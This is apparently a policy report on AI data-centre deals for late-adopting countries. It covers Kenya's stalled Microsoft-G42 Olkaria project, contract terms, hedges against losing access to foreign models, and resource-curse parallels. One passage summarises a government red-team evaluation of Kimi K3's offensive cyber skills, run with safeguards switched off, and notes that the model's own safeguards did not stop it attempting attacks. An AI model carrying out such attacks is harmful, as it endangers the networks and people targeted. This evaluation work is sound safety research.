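In May 2024, during President William Ruto's state visit to Washington, Microsoft and G42 announced a $1 billion package for Kenya. The main item was a geothermal-powered data centre at Olkaria, in the Rift Valley, that would provide Microsoft's Azure cloud service to East Africa. The package also included a language model in Swahili and English, an innovation lab, training, internet cables and help with secure cloud services. Kenya was to use the data centre for government services and adopt a "cloud-first" policy, encouraging public bodies to move their data and computing to the cloud. The parties signed a letter of intent, which the US and Emirati governments had helped to draft. Such letters record what the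 parties hope to agree and usually don't oblige anyone to build.

Sources give different sizes for the data centre. Kenya's presidency described a first facility of 100 MW, which G42 and a local developer, EcoCloud, would expand over the years. *A $1 billion Microsoft data center is stalling* (Tolomia, 2026) gives a long-term target of 1 GW and mentions separate talks with EcoCloud about a 60 MW facility. Business Daily's *Kenya, Microsoft differ on Sh129bn data centre* describes the project itself as growing from 60 MW to 1 GW.

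Ruto blamed a shortage of electricity. Kimani (2026), in *Kenya's $1B Microsoft data centre project in limbo over power concerns*, reports that in November 2025 he told Kenyans living in Qatar that the country had 2,300 MW, that one data centre would need 1,000, and that evening power cuts were already necessary. In the spring of 2026 he put installed capacity at about 3,000 MW and said the data centre would need a third of it. He said that switching it on would mean having to "shut off power for half the country".

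That comparison is misleading because it sets the final size of the campus against today's grid. Business Daily puts the cost of AI data centres at $10 million to $20 million per megawatt, so $1 billion would buy 50 to 100 MW, or about 2 to 3% of national capacity. Even that might have been difficult to supply on a grid with power cuts every evening. But Ruto also had a reason to stress the shortage. He was using the project to defend an unpopular plan to raise $38 billion for energy and other infrastructure, partly by selling state assets, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall ‘problem’ scuppers Kenya’s $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

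Funding was at least as big an obstacle. Officials told Semafor that the technology ministry had asked the Treasury in 2025 to release funds for the project, but that the Treasury had not approved the request. By August 2025 it was clear that the data centre would miss its May 2026 opening target.

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *Microsoft's African Data Center Falters on Payment Demands* reported that Microsoft and G42 had asked Kenya's government to pay for a certain amount of capacity every year. The talks broke down when the government would not guarantee as much as Microsoft requested. According to Business Daily, Microsoft also wanted Kenya to line up customers in neighbouring countries and guarantee regional network connections. John Tanui, the senior official responsible for IT, objected that cloud customers pay for what they use and that Kenya could not make commitments for other countries.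 He added that other data centres in Kenya, including Oracle's, had asked the government only for power, connectivity and security.

The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands* explains that the companies wanted the government to commit to buying capacity because Kenyan businesses alone could not fill a $1 billion facility, and because financiers increasingly insist on guaranteed revenue in countries they consider risky. Kenya had a tight budget and was disputing the conditions of its programme with the International Monetary Fund. Both positions were reasonable, but Microsoft knows the cloud market far better than the Kenyan Treasury does. If Microsoft doubted that enough customers would come, the Treasury had little reason to risk public money by assuming they would.

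Officially, the project has not been cancelled. In May, TechCentral reported Tanui's statement that it was "not failed or withdrawn", and the companies may build something smaller. But in August, *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (Africa Confidential, 2026) described it as suspended. In September, Microsoft chose a specialist in government relations to lead its East African business, and *Microsoft Names Angela Nganga East Africa Lead* (Whitehead, 2026) called Olkaria the company's most stalled African project.

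Other companies have continued in Kenya under different arrangements. Telecompaper's *Oracle discusses Nairobi Region progress with Kenyan government* (2026) reports that Oracle, which will use a local company's data centre in Nairobi, was moving closer to launching its cloud service in November. Kenya's refusal does not seem to have driven away every large cloud company, but the country may still have lost a bigger campus as a result. In April, Microsoft announced a $329 million expansion in South Africa, where existing private demand makes a guarantee less necessary.

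### What a purchase guarantee costs

Bloomberg did not report how much Microsoft asked for, so take an invented guarantee of $100 million a year for ten years. Money due later costs less in today's terms. At a discount rate of 10% a year, a payment of $100 million at the end of the tenth year has a present value of about $39 million. All ten payments together come to

$100 million × (1 − 1.1⁻¹⁰) / 0.1 ≈ $614 million.

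If the state uses only 40% of the capacity, 60% of this sum, or about $369 million, goes to capacity it doesn't use. The next table compares that case with two others. In one, use grows steadily. In the other, the state uses all the capacity, but the market price of computing falls by 20% a year while the contract price stays fixed.

| Case | Present value of payments | Value of the computing used | Loss |
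|---|---|---|---|
| State uses 40% every year | $614 million | $246 million | $369 million |
| Use grows from 10% in the first year to 100% in the tenth | $614 million | $290 million | $324 million |
| State uses all of it, but market prices fall 20% a year | $614 million | $320 million | $295 million |

In the second case, a slow start is expensive because the state wastes the most in the early years, when the payments weigh most. In the third case, the government plans its needs perfectly and still pays nearly twice what the computing is worth. A real guarantee could suffer from low use and falling prices at once.

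An operator that spends $1 billion and wants to recover it over ten years with a 10% return needs about $163 million a year on top of its running costs. The guarantee would cover about three fifths of that, and lenders could treat it almost as a government loan guarantee. Because the government would then carry much of an owner's risk without owning any of the data centre, it would have a good case for asking for shares in the project, or for part of the revenue once sales exceed the guarantee.

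A host can also offer a smaller guarantee. The Next Web suggests a shorter contract or a smaller first stage. A five-year guarantee of the same annual amount has a present value of $379 million. If the host uses 40% of it, the loss falls to $227 million. The host could let the guarantee rise in steps as ministries move their systems to the cloud, tie the price to the market, or insist on the right to resell unused capacity. In the ten-year case, reselling the unused 60% at half price would recover about $184 million.

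### Long-term power contracts

The host can get the reverse of an offtake guarantee through a *take-or-pay* electricity contract, in which the operator commits to paying for a minimum amount of power each year whether or not it uses it. This protects a utility that has borrowed to build a power station, but only if the contract lasts as long as the loan. With a 25-year loan of $3 billion at 8%, the utility would still owe about $2.4 billion when a ten-year power contract ended, so the host should ask for an exit charge equal to the remaining debt. The operator's parent company should guarantee the charge, because the local subsidiary may own little besides used equipment.

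Operators generally want a fixed electricity price, but if the cost of generating power rises, the utility takes the loss or passes it on to households. A price that follows the cost of generation avoids this. Contracts made directly with the generating company may also raise household tariffs. Julius Okoth, a Kenyan activist, warns in *From blooms to bytes* that the Olkaria campus would probably buy from the state generator and bypass Kenya Power, the distributor, which relies on large industrial customers to keep household tariffs down. Okoth was predicting the terms of an unpublished contract. A government could meet his objection by charging direct buyers a fee for the upkeep of the grid.

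A developer may instead bring its own power. In August 2026 the Greek company Amaco proposed a $1.5 billion AI data centre in Mombasa that would run entirely off the national grid (Whitehead, 2026, *Greek Firm Proposes $1.5bn Off-Grid AI Data Centre in Mombasa*). The utility would then take on no new debt, but the host would give up the leverage it gets from controlling the grid connection.

### Reviews and milestones

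A *review clause* obliges both sides to reopen certain terms at fixed dates, or after an event such as a large change in prices. The host should schedule a review shortly before the operator decides where to put its next generation of chips.

It is at least as important that the contract says what happens if the two sides fail to agree. If the old terms continue, whichever side prefers them can refuse every proposal. A host therefore needs an independent expert or tribunal that can settle the matter within limits the contract sets. The contract should also list the terms open to review, because a review of everything lets the operator ask for a longer tax holiday.

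*Milestones* protect the host from a project that never gets built. The contract sets dates for financing, construction and opening, and the developer loses its land or tax benefits if it misses them. Kenya's letter of intent lacked this protection. The cloud region was to open within 24 months of the signing of the definitive agreements, so the 24 months would not begin until those were signed. Calendar dates would avoid this problem, and if the developer missed them, the government could offer the site and its electricity to someone else.

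The contract also needs to set out the consequences of missing a deadline from the beginning. A government that takes back a site under a term the investor accepted is much safer before a tribunal than one that revokes a permit because it has lost patience. The operator should get more time if the grid connection is late. Responsibility for delay over an American export licence is harder to assign, since neither party controls it. One solution is to extend the deadline once, for perhaps a year, and then let either side leave without penalty.

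### Promises to build local capacity

*Local-capacity obligations* require the operator to train people, support universities, hire locally or reserve computing for local users. Many such promises are too vague to enforce. The Kenyan package included AI training for all government employees and a cybersecurity programme for more than 2,000 people a year, a target that can at least be checked. Engineers from Microsoft's development centre in Nairobi, which had 500 employees at the time, were to mentor users of the innovation lab. According to *Microsoft's Nairobi Africa Development Centre Reportedly Closing Its Engineering Operations* (Whitehead, 2026), staff learned on 12 October 2026 that Microsoft was closing the centre's engineering operations. If so, the engineers who were supposed to do the mentoring will probably be gone before the commitment ends.

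A promise of computing time is easier to enforce than a promise of mentoring, because a university can tell each month whether it has received its share. The cost is also easy to estimate. If a data centre campus earns $9 billion a year, reserving 1% of its capacity costs the operator up to $90 million annually, and much less if some of that capacity would have stood idle. For training, the host can ask for a fixed annual budget and a deposit that the operator forfeits if it doesn't spend that budget. These terms cover computing inside the country, and guaranteeing access to a foreign developer's models requires different terms.

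### Who bears the risk under each term

| Term | Who bears which risk | What the host should ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Freezing clause | Host bears the cost of being unable to apply new laws to the project | A limit to named taxes, an end date of five to ten years, and no cover for environmental, labour or safety law |
| Economic-equilibrium or hybrid clause | Host pays for the effect of new laws on the investor's profit | A minimum loss before compensation is due, and a matching payment to the host when new laws help the investor |
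| Investment-treaty arbitration | Host pays for unfair or discriminatory treatment, including by its cities and provinces | Negotiation before any claim, and a contractual right to bring its own claims |
| Offtake guarantee | Host bears the risk of low use and falling prices | Lower volumes at the start, market-linked prices, resale rights, and shares or revenue above the guarantee |
| Take-or-pay power contract | Operator bears the risk of using less power than planned | A term as long as the utility's loan, an exit charge, and a guarantee from the parent company |
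| Review clause | Both bear the risk of worse terms later | A date before the chips need replacing, a short list of open terms, and an independent decision if talks fail |
| Milestones | Operator bears the risk of its own delay | Calendar dates, and automatic return of land and tax benefits |
| Local-capacity obligations | Operator bears the cost, host the risk of empty promises | Computing time, fixed budgets and a deposit |

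## Can a country protect itself against losing model access?

A late-adopting country cannot rule out losing access to the strongest foreign models, but for a few hundred million dollars it can keep its most important public services running if that happens. Written guarantees of access are cheaper but offer less protection. Building its own frontier model would cost billions, and the model would still run on imported chips.

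Leicht distinguishes three dangers. A developer may raise its prices or sell foreigners a weaker product. It may ration access when computing power is scarce, since the chips that serve Brazil could also serve American customers or train the next model. The developer's government may also cut the country off, as the US did in June 2026. A measure that protects against one of these dangers may not protect against the others.

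| Protection | Rough cost | What it protects against | What still depends on a foreign decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract with a developer | Legal fees, perhaps a higher price | Price rises, rationing, sudden retirement of a model | Whether the developer's government lets it deliver |
| Agreement with the supplier state | Concessions in other fields | Cut-offs without warning or stated reasons | Whether that state keeps its word |
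| Licensed closed model on domestic servers | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars, plus strict security | Rationing, broken connections, foreign access to sensitive data | The licence, new versions, replacement chips |
| Open-weight model on domestic servers | Tens to hundreds of millions of dollars | Loss of closed models | New releases, replacement chips |
| Regional pool of computing power | Similar or higher, but shared | The same, for countries that cannot pay alone | Replacement chips, and the partners' decisions |
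| National frontier model | Billions of dollars, rising every year | Loss of any foreign model | Chips and the machines that make them |

### What a developer's promise is worth

A developer can promise things within its control, such as a price cap, reserved computing power or a year's notice before it retires a model. But it cannot promise to keep providing access if its own government forbids it, and contracts normally excuse a party when the law prevents it from meeting its obligations.

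A contract could still require the developer to pay compensation. But a cut-off like the one in June affects every foreign customer at once, so a developer that had signed such terms with fifty governments would owe all fifty in the same week. Few developers would accept that risk, and compensation would not get a hospital's software working again.

Buying through an intermediary doesn't protect a country from losing access. In June, businesses that reached Anthropic's models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time as everyone else, because the order applied to the developer. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different countries, with an open-weight model as a third option. This is harder for a country that has promised the US government that it will keep out Chinese technology.

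### What a government-to-government guarantee would have to contain

Only the supplier state can promise not to use its own powers. In June 2026, Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend* noted that formal agreements to guarantee access and reduce the risk of a cut-off did not yet exist. Woodward and Rogoyski list what they should include: published criteria for restrictions, consultation in advance, exemptions for allies and remedies. The events of 2026 suggest some further terms. A useful guarantee would

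- cover every model that American businesses can buy, because a list of named models would be out of date within months;
- bind the whole government, because a promise from one department might not stop another from imposing restrictions;
- cover use inside the country, which the June letter also restricted;
- keep named users, such as hospitals and grid operators, connected for long enough to switch to something else;
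- give the country a remedy it can apply by itself, such as the right to keep running the last version it had, or to suspend its own promises about Chinese equipment.

The last of these matters because a tribunal ruling three years later would be little use.

The United States is very unlikely to sign such an agreement without an exception for national security, which was its reason for the June order. A president can usually withdraw from an agreement of this kind, and a later act of Congress would override it in American courts. A guarantee would therefore make a cut-off slower and politically harder, but not impossible. Even so, an agreement would have helped in June by giving US officials a list of foreign users to exempt first.

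Just Security's template is the International Energy Agency, which industrial countries founded after the 1973 oil crisis. Its members must hold emergency oil reserves and act together when supply fails. Leicht objects that countries cannot stockpile AI output as they store gas for the winter. But a country can store a model's weights and keep spare servers, and a group of countries could agree to lend each other capacity. Lending would work only for models that the members already hold, since losing access to a closed model would probably affect several of them at once.

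### Who operates the data centres outside the United States?

Many governments hope that a data centre on their own soil will protect their access to models. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) studied 775 data-centre projects outside the US to see which governments could claim authority over them. International law lets a state regulate what happens on its territory and, in some circumstances, what its companies do abroad. An American company that runs a data centre in Brazil may therefore be subject to both countries' rules.

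The researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity about each of 193 countries, then checked the news reports, government announcements and industry sources by hand. They found existing and planned projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. Because few projects disclose their chip counts, they used investment as a stand-in for computing capacity.

| Who operates the data centre | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
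|---|---|---|---|
| American company | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Company from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

Dependence on American companies goes beyond their role as operators. They were involved in some way, such as by owning the project or supplying hardware, in projects that made up 93% of the AI investment. Every AI project whose chips the researchers could identify used American-designed chips.

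Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing capacity the US government could reach by law. Another research firm had estimated that 54% was inside the United States. American companies were known to run 48% of the remaining 46%, which brings the total to 76%. This estimate treats every data centre with an unidentified operator as beyond American reach. If those data centres resembled the rest, American companies would run about 75% of the foreign capacity, and the total would be nearly 90%. However, Chinese data centres are under-reported, and counting them fully would lower the figure. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, before the large Gulf deals. The exact number is uncertain, but only a very large error would reverse the finding that host-country companies run a small part of the foreign capacity.

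The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, looked only at projects that governments back in the name of "sovereign AI". Its index covered 139 projects in 56 jurisdictions when it was published in April 2026, according to Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, a post by one of the index's authors. About 69% of the projects disclosed a foreign partner. CNAS's August update, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, covered 184 projects, of which 63% disclosed a foreign partner. Four fifths of the projects with a foreign partner had an American one, and Nvidia supplied the chips for 45% of the infrastructure projects.

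The fall may mean that governments are finding more partners at home, or that they are disclosing less. A project with no named foreign partner can still run on Nvidia chips. CNAS concludes that countries that build national data centres to escape American cloud companies still depend on American technology, just at another layer.

How much a country can lose depends heavily on which layer of the AI supply chain foreign suppliers control. A government that owns its servers and has the model weights on them can lose only future shipments of chips, so it has time to negotiate or find another supplier.

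### Running models on domestic servers

A country can run closed or open-weight models at home, and the two need different data centres. The developer of a closed model, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, licenses it and will want the weights protected from theft. Leicht argues in *Datacenter Delusions* that governments that want to host closed frontier models therefore need data centres built to resist espionage. A country that runs only open-weight models may need much less of that security, since anyone can download the weights. Leicht found that most middle-power projects made few special security provisions, and so were not preparing specifically for either use.

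Leicht also thinks that running all of a country's AI at home is a "moving target". The computing needed depends on how many people use AI, how efficient the models become and how much computing each answer takes, all of which change quickly. Domestic computing is also likely to cost more than imports in countries with expensive electricity, so their governments would have to subsidise it or oblige companies to use it. These countries would still have to import new chips and models.

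Hosting a licensed closed model domestically gives little protection against a cut-off if the developer holds the encryption keys or the licence needs renewing every year. It does protect confidential data, and it reserves capacity for the country, so it is a reasonable way to guard against rationing.

Woodward and Rogoyski accept that training a frontier model is out of reach for most countries and propose a cheaper portfolio. Its main items are

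- domestic servers for government and critical infrastructure, at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars;
- open-weight models adapted to national languages and needs, at under $10 million per model;
- staff who can test, adapt and run models, at tens of millions of dollars a year;
- legal control over data and the power to audit AI systems, at modest cost.

These figures are presented as orders of magnitude, but they show that staff can cost more than hardware. If a government spends $100 million on servers that last five years and $30 million a year on staff, it will spend $150 million on staff over the life of the servers. In that case, a government that budgets for a supercomputer but not for staff has funded less than half the cost of the protection.

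Leicht and the Surrey researchers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Leicht objects to running *all* domestic AI at home, but he accepts that some uses, such as managing a power grid, are too sensitive or too important to place abroad. The portfolio covers roughly those uses. Britain has built something like it by expanding public computing and funding domestic firms and an institute that tests models. Its main public AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while a single cluster for training frontier models draws 25 to 35 times as much.

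### Are open-weight models good insurance?

The portfolio depends on open-weight models being good enough to fall back on. The strongest test case in mid-2026 was Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the weights under a custom licence that lets others run the model on their own machines.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well the open-weight model Kimi K3 could hack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). In one test, models had to turn 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, ahead of the best earlier open-weight model, GLM-5.2, at 24%. But it never gained full control of the target, which the most capable closed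 models did in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

In the other test, models had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11 and the best American models reached step 28.5. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven.

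The comparison favours the closed models somewhat, because the testers switched off the safeguards that ordinary customers face. The test network also had no active defenders and included a deliberate way in. Hacking is only one skill, and for general ability, Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the best open-weight models trailed closed ones by about four months. A LessWrong post, *How far behind are open models?*, found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can train for tests they have seen. In July, UK AISI put the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten. It had not yet tested K3 on the same tasks, and developers have since released stronger closed models.

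A delay of less than a year matters little to a ministry that summarises documents or translates letters. Woodward and Rogoyski add that much of the routine work of cyber defence, such as sorting through logs and deciding which flaws to fix first, doesn't need the strongest model. The delay matters more when an attacker has a better model. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, so a government that installs it has to set its own limits.

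A country can store a model's weights cheaply. At one byte per parameter, K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, which fits on an ordinary external hard drive. Running K3 costs far more, because Moonshot recommends groups of at least 64 specialised chips. Woodward and Rogoyski put a cluster of 100,000 chips at $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so one group of 64 would cost roughly $2 million to $3 million. A budget of $100 million would buy between 30 and 50 groups, though a small buyer would probably pay more per chip. A country that has saved the weights but has no such servers must rent them, perhaps from the cloud companies it wanted to avoid.

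A fallback open model also becomes less useful the longer a country goes without access to closed models. If the open model starts four months behind and no new one is released, the country will be sixteen months behind after a year. A country relying on this fallback therefore needs further open releases, which both supplier states could restrict.

### The political risk to open weights

In July 2026, Chinese authorities talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the country's best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). On 17 July, President Xi Jinping called for encouraging open source. Webster (2026) points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the same speech also called for security and control, and argues that Beijing had not decided how to balance these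 with openness, although some observers took Xi's call as settled policy.

On 16 October, China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover the deployment abroad of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces, or anything already public. Open-source exports would get a simplified licence. *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) reports that six days later, a social media account linked to Chinese state television announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered their models for open release and use abroad.

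The releases continue for now. But the proposal would leave foreigners free to use the online service, which the developer can switch off, and require a licence for the copy they could keep. A country looking for insurance would want the reverse. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion article, interprets the proposal as Beijing making clear that it can stop the outflow, even though it has not done so.

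The American risk is different because Washington cannot stop a Chinese company from publishing a model, but it can restrict who uses or hosts one. Reports in July that the US was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models drew quick protests. An association of small technology companies wrote to the administration on behalf of 179 founders and members, and a group that included Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta published a joint defence of open weights. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, OpenAI and Anthropic were arguing the opposite in Washington that week. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after a model is published, but only at the right chokepoints.

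A country that falls back on an open-weight model may still depend on the companies that rent out chips, since most users of a model as large as K3 would run it on somebody else's servers. If American cloud companies had to stop hosting Chinese models, a country that relied on those companies would lose its fallback, and perhaps its main supplier, through the decisions of one government. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to store their own copies of the weights and regularly practise switching to them. American open-weight models would avoid some of this risk. Many national projects already build on them, and Meta's Llama is the base for 14 of the 25 model projects in the CNAS index that disclose their base model.

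### Sharing the cost with neighbours

Countries can more easily afford servers and skilled staff if they share the cost. The European Union plans four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 chips each. On a much smaller scale, the University of Cape Town leads an African initiative with a $4.2 million grant that aims to serve about 300 researchers at five or more institutions by its third year. A country can also place its computing in a friendly country. In February 2025, France and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a one-gigawatt data centre in France for Emirati use, with "virtual data embassies", or protected cloud facilities, in both countries.

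Countries can reduce the cost of protection by sharing a data centre. But a shared centre that Malaysia and its neighbours ran themselves would still need American licences for advanced chips, and each country would also depend on its partners. If five countries share one centre and all lose a closed model on the same day, each will want more than its usual share of the servers, so the agreement has to fix the shares beforehand. Leicht suggests that allies could also share a fallback developer. Mistral, for example, might survive as a joint European reserve even if it never reaches the frontier.

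### A national frontier model, and the example of Galileo

A country with its own frontier model is protected against every foreign decision about models, but the cost of training one keeps rising. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 to 3.5 a year, depending on the period. Better algorithms also halve the computing needed for a given level of ability about every eight months, so the same spending goes 2.8 times as far each year. Together, these trends multiply the leaders' effective spending on training by roughly seven to ten each year. A country that spent a tenth as much as the leaders would therefore be about a year behind, even if it knew everything they know. It could download a better model for free, as long as the best open-weight models stay only about four months behind the frontier.

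National models can still be worth having for particular jobs. CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) gives the example of Apertus, which Switzerland trained from scratch. Apertus is well below the frontier, but the canton of Ticino adapted it to translate confidential documents and got better results than with Meta's Llama Scout. Leicht warns that a government that mistakes such a model for a route to the frontier may push its ministries and companies to use the weaker product, and keep paying for it for years because admitting failure would be embarrassing.

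The usual precedent for duplicating a foreign technology is Galileo, the satellite navigation system that Europe paid for because the United States could still deny it GPS in a crisis. Woodward and Rogoyski think assurances of access to AI are even less believable, since the models belong to private companies that answer to shareholders and creditors as well as to their government.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, succeeded partly because its target was fairly stable. A position accurate to a few metres is as useful today as it was in 2000, and a satellite works for many years after launch. If a project to copy the frontier models of 2026 took as long, it would finish in the 2040s, when those models would probably be out of date. Galileo is a better example of how to build a backup than of how to match the frontier. Europeans didn't have to give up GPS when Galileo opened,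 because modern phones use both systems at once and keep working if one fails. A government can do something similar by writing software that works with several AI models and keeping one of them on its own servers.

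## Can hosting AI data centres bring a resource curse?

Many governments hope that hosting foreign data centres will help pay for domestic servers, trained staff and spare power. Countries that found oil, gas or copper had similar hopes, but many of them later grew more slowly than countries with few minerals. Economists call this the *resource curse*, and they usually give four reasons for it.

- A booming industry draws workers and capital away from the others. Its exports also raise the value of the currency, so a factory that sells a shirt abroad for $10 gets less local money for it just as its wages are rising. This is *Dutch disease*, after the decline of Dutch manufacturing that followed the discovery of the Groningen gas field in 1959.
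- Commodity prices swing widely. Governments tend to spend and borrow freely in good years, then stop building roads and schools when the price falls.
- Oil that costs $10 a barrel to extract and sells for $70 yields $60 of *rent*, which is income above what is needed to keep capital and labour in the industry. When that much money depends on a government licence, lobbying or bribery can pay better than running a business. Economists call this *rent-seeking*.
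- A government that lives on oil income needs little from its taxpayers, so it has less reason to answer to them or to help them prosper.

### Does the curse exist?

The modern debate began when Sachs and Warner (1995), in *Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth*, found that countries with large resource exports relative to GDP in 1971 tended to grow slowly over the next eighteen years. The link remained when they allowed for starting income, trade policy, government efficiency and investment. Six years later, in *The curse of natural resources*, they added that resource-rich countries tended to have high prices and, perhaps for that reason, missed out on growth through exports, a pattern that fits Dutch disease.

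But Norway, Botswana and Australia are rich in resources and did well. Halvor Mehlum, Karl Moene and Ragnar Torvik (2006), in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, explained such cases by the quality of a country's institutions, which they scored from 0 to 1 on matters such as the rule of law, corruption and the risk of expropriation. In their estimate for 87 countries, the effect of resource exports on yearly growth was

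−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

In a country with an institutional quality score of 0.4, growth is about 0.8 percentage points a year slower when resource exports are larger by a tenth of national income. The effect disappears at a score of 0.93, and 15 of the 87 countries scored above that. However, the scores date from the 1980s, when much of the growth had already happened, so better institutions may be partly a result of growth as well as a cause of it.

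Christa Brunnschweiler and Erwin Bulte (2008), in *The Resource Curse Revisited and Revised*, objected to Sachs and Warner's measure of resource wealth, which is resource exports as a share of GDP. If two countries each export $10 billion of copper, and one has a GDP of $20 billion and the other $200 billion, the first looks ten times as resource-rich, but it may simply be a country whose other industries failed. Brunnschweiler and Bulte instead used estimates of the value of minerals in the ground, and found that higher values went with faster growth and better institutions. They also found that dependence on resource exports had no effect on growth once they allowed for the causes of that dependence.

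Their measure has a similar flaw. Frederick van der Ploeg and Steven Poelhekke pointed out in 2010 that the World Bank had calculated the value of minerals in the ground from current rents. Using other data, they found no direct effect in either direction, but they did find that resource income makes already unstable countries more volatile, which slows their growth. Economists still disagree about how large the curse is and whether it exists at all, but it now looks unlikely that resources make countries poor as a general rule. The danger is greatest where a government that few people can hold to account receives a large but unsteady income.

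### Jobs, taxes and power bills

The US state of Virginia has the world's largest concentration of data centres. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a report by the state legislature's audit commission, JLARC, found that a typical building of 250,000 square feet employs about 1,500 people on site at the height of construction, which takes 12 to 18 months. After that it employs about 50, half of them contractors. It is therefore implausible that data centres would cause Dutch disease by drawing workers away from other industries, except perhaps electricians during a building boom.

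A data centre is also unlikely to push up the exchange rate much. A campus that earns $9 billion a year after running costs sends most of that abroad to buy chips and pay returns to foreign owners. At a power price of $80 per megawatt-hour (MWh), a 1 GW campus pays about $640 million a year for electricity, which is probably the largest sum that stays in the country.

Data centres compete with other industries mainly for electricity. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office. Where electricity is scarce, a factory that can't get a grid connection suffers much as it would if it had lost its workers to an oil company. Household bills may also rise. Consultants for JLARC, Virginia's legislative audit commission, estimated that a typical customer of the state's largest utility could pay $14 to $37 more a month by 2040, excluding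 inflation, because of the power stations and lines that data centres need. The commission expected bills to rise even though it thought the rates then in force allocated costs fairly.

Data centres have a mixed record on tax revenue. Virginia exempts data-centre equipment from sales tax, which cost the state $928 million in 2023. JLARC calculated that over ten years the state got back 48 cents for each dollar it gave up. Companies replace the equipment every few years, so the exemption costs the state money again with each generation of chips. Some counties do very well because they tax the equipment themselves. In the five counties and cities with the most mature industry, data centres supplied from less than 1% to 31% of local revenue. A national government bargaining with an operator could copy the counties and tax the equipment each year instead of exempting it.

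JLARC found that most of Virginia's data centres used no more water than a large office building, though a few used far more. The difference depends mostly on cooling, since systems that evaporate water use less electricity but much more water. Virginia is rich and gets plenty of rain, so its experience is a poor guide for a dry place.

### Is there any rent to collect?

A resource curse requires large revenues, and a host country's share of the wealth from AI is small. Its best claim to rent is power that is available soon. On the Carnegie figures, an operator with no other site ready could pay about double the American electricity price to open a year earlier. For 1 GW, over twelve years and at a 10% discount rate, that premium comes to about $650 million a year. By comparison, a government that takes 70% of the earnings from an oil field earning $5 billion a year would get $3.5 billion,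 more than five times as much.

The $650 million is also a ceiling, because it assumes that nobody else can offer power as quickly. Once several countries can, competition between them will remove the premium. Cheap electricity alone saves an operator little, so the host will have no other rent to collect. Most of the rent in AI goes to companies further up the supply chain. Nvidia, for example, has recently had a gross margin of about 70% or more.

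This weakens the argument about taxpayers, because in a country of fifty million people $650 million is $13 each, too little to fund a government. Income from hosting can still be unsteady. A take-or-pay power contract brings in the same sum every year, but a share of revenue falls as the chips age and may stop if the operator doesn't replace them.

Rent-seeking is the main mechanism to worry about, because it can happen even if the treasury receives nothing. On the Carnegie estimates, an official who can get a 100 MW site connected to the grid a year earlier can grant a favour worth more than $500 million. If the government charges nothing for the earlier connection, its whole value goes to whoever gets it. Auctioning connections would turn some of that value into public revenue and make it harder for officials to hand out favours privately.

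### Tax competition and enclaves

Tax competition is a closer parallel to hosting than oil is. Suppose two countries suit a company equally well, and its campus would pay $200 million a year in tax in either. If one country offers to accept $150 million, the other does better by offering $120 million than by losing the campus, and the bidding continues until the winner keeps little more than it costs to serve the site. Both countries would be better off if neither bid, but neither can trust the other to refuse.

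GZERO Media's *Small countries are betting big on AI data centers* compares the current rush to host data centres to the way small countries once competed for banks and offshore finance through favourable tax policies. The comparison is probably too favourable to data centres, because a data centre needs a power station, while a company registered in the Cayman Islands needs only a letterbox, so the small fees the government collects from many thousands of companies are nearly all profit.

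An international agreement on a 15% minimum tax slightly limits how far countries can outbid each other with tax breaks. A host country can charge large multinationals a top-up tax to bring their rate there to 15%. American groups still have to pay this tax, although in January 2026 they gained an exemption from the top-up taxes that other countries charge on their foreign profits. However, the agreement exempts an amount of profit proportional to the value of a company's local buildings and equipment, which is high for data centres.

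The other parallel is the *export enclave*, a site that imports its inputs, sells its output abroad and buys little from the surrounding economy. Many mines and some factories in special economic zones are like this. Clothing factories in these zones at least hire thousands of people, whereas a data centre that serves foreign users employs far fewer and buys mainly electricity. Local firms gain little from having it nearby, since they could use the same models over the internet. An enclave isn't a curse unless it damages other industries by taking power or water they need. The more likely outcome is that the government spends money expecting large benefits and the country gains little.

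### Trinidad and Tobago

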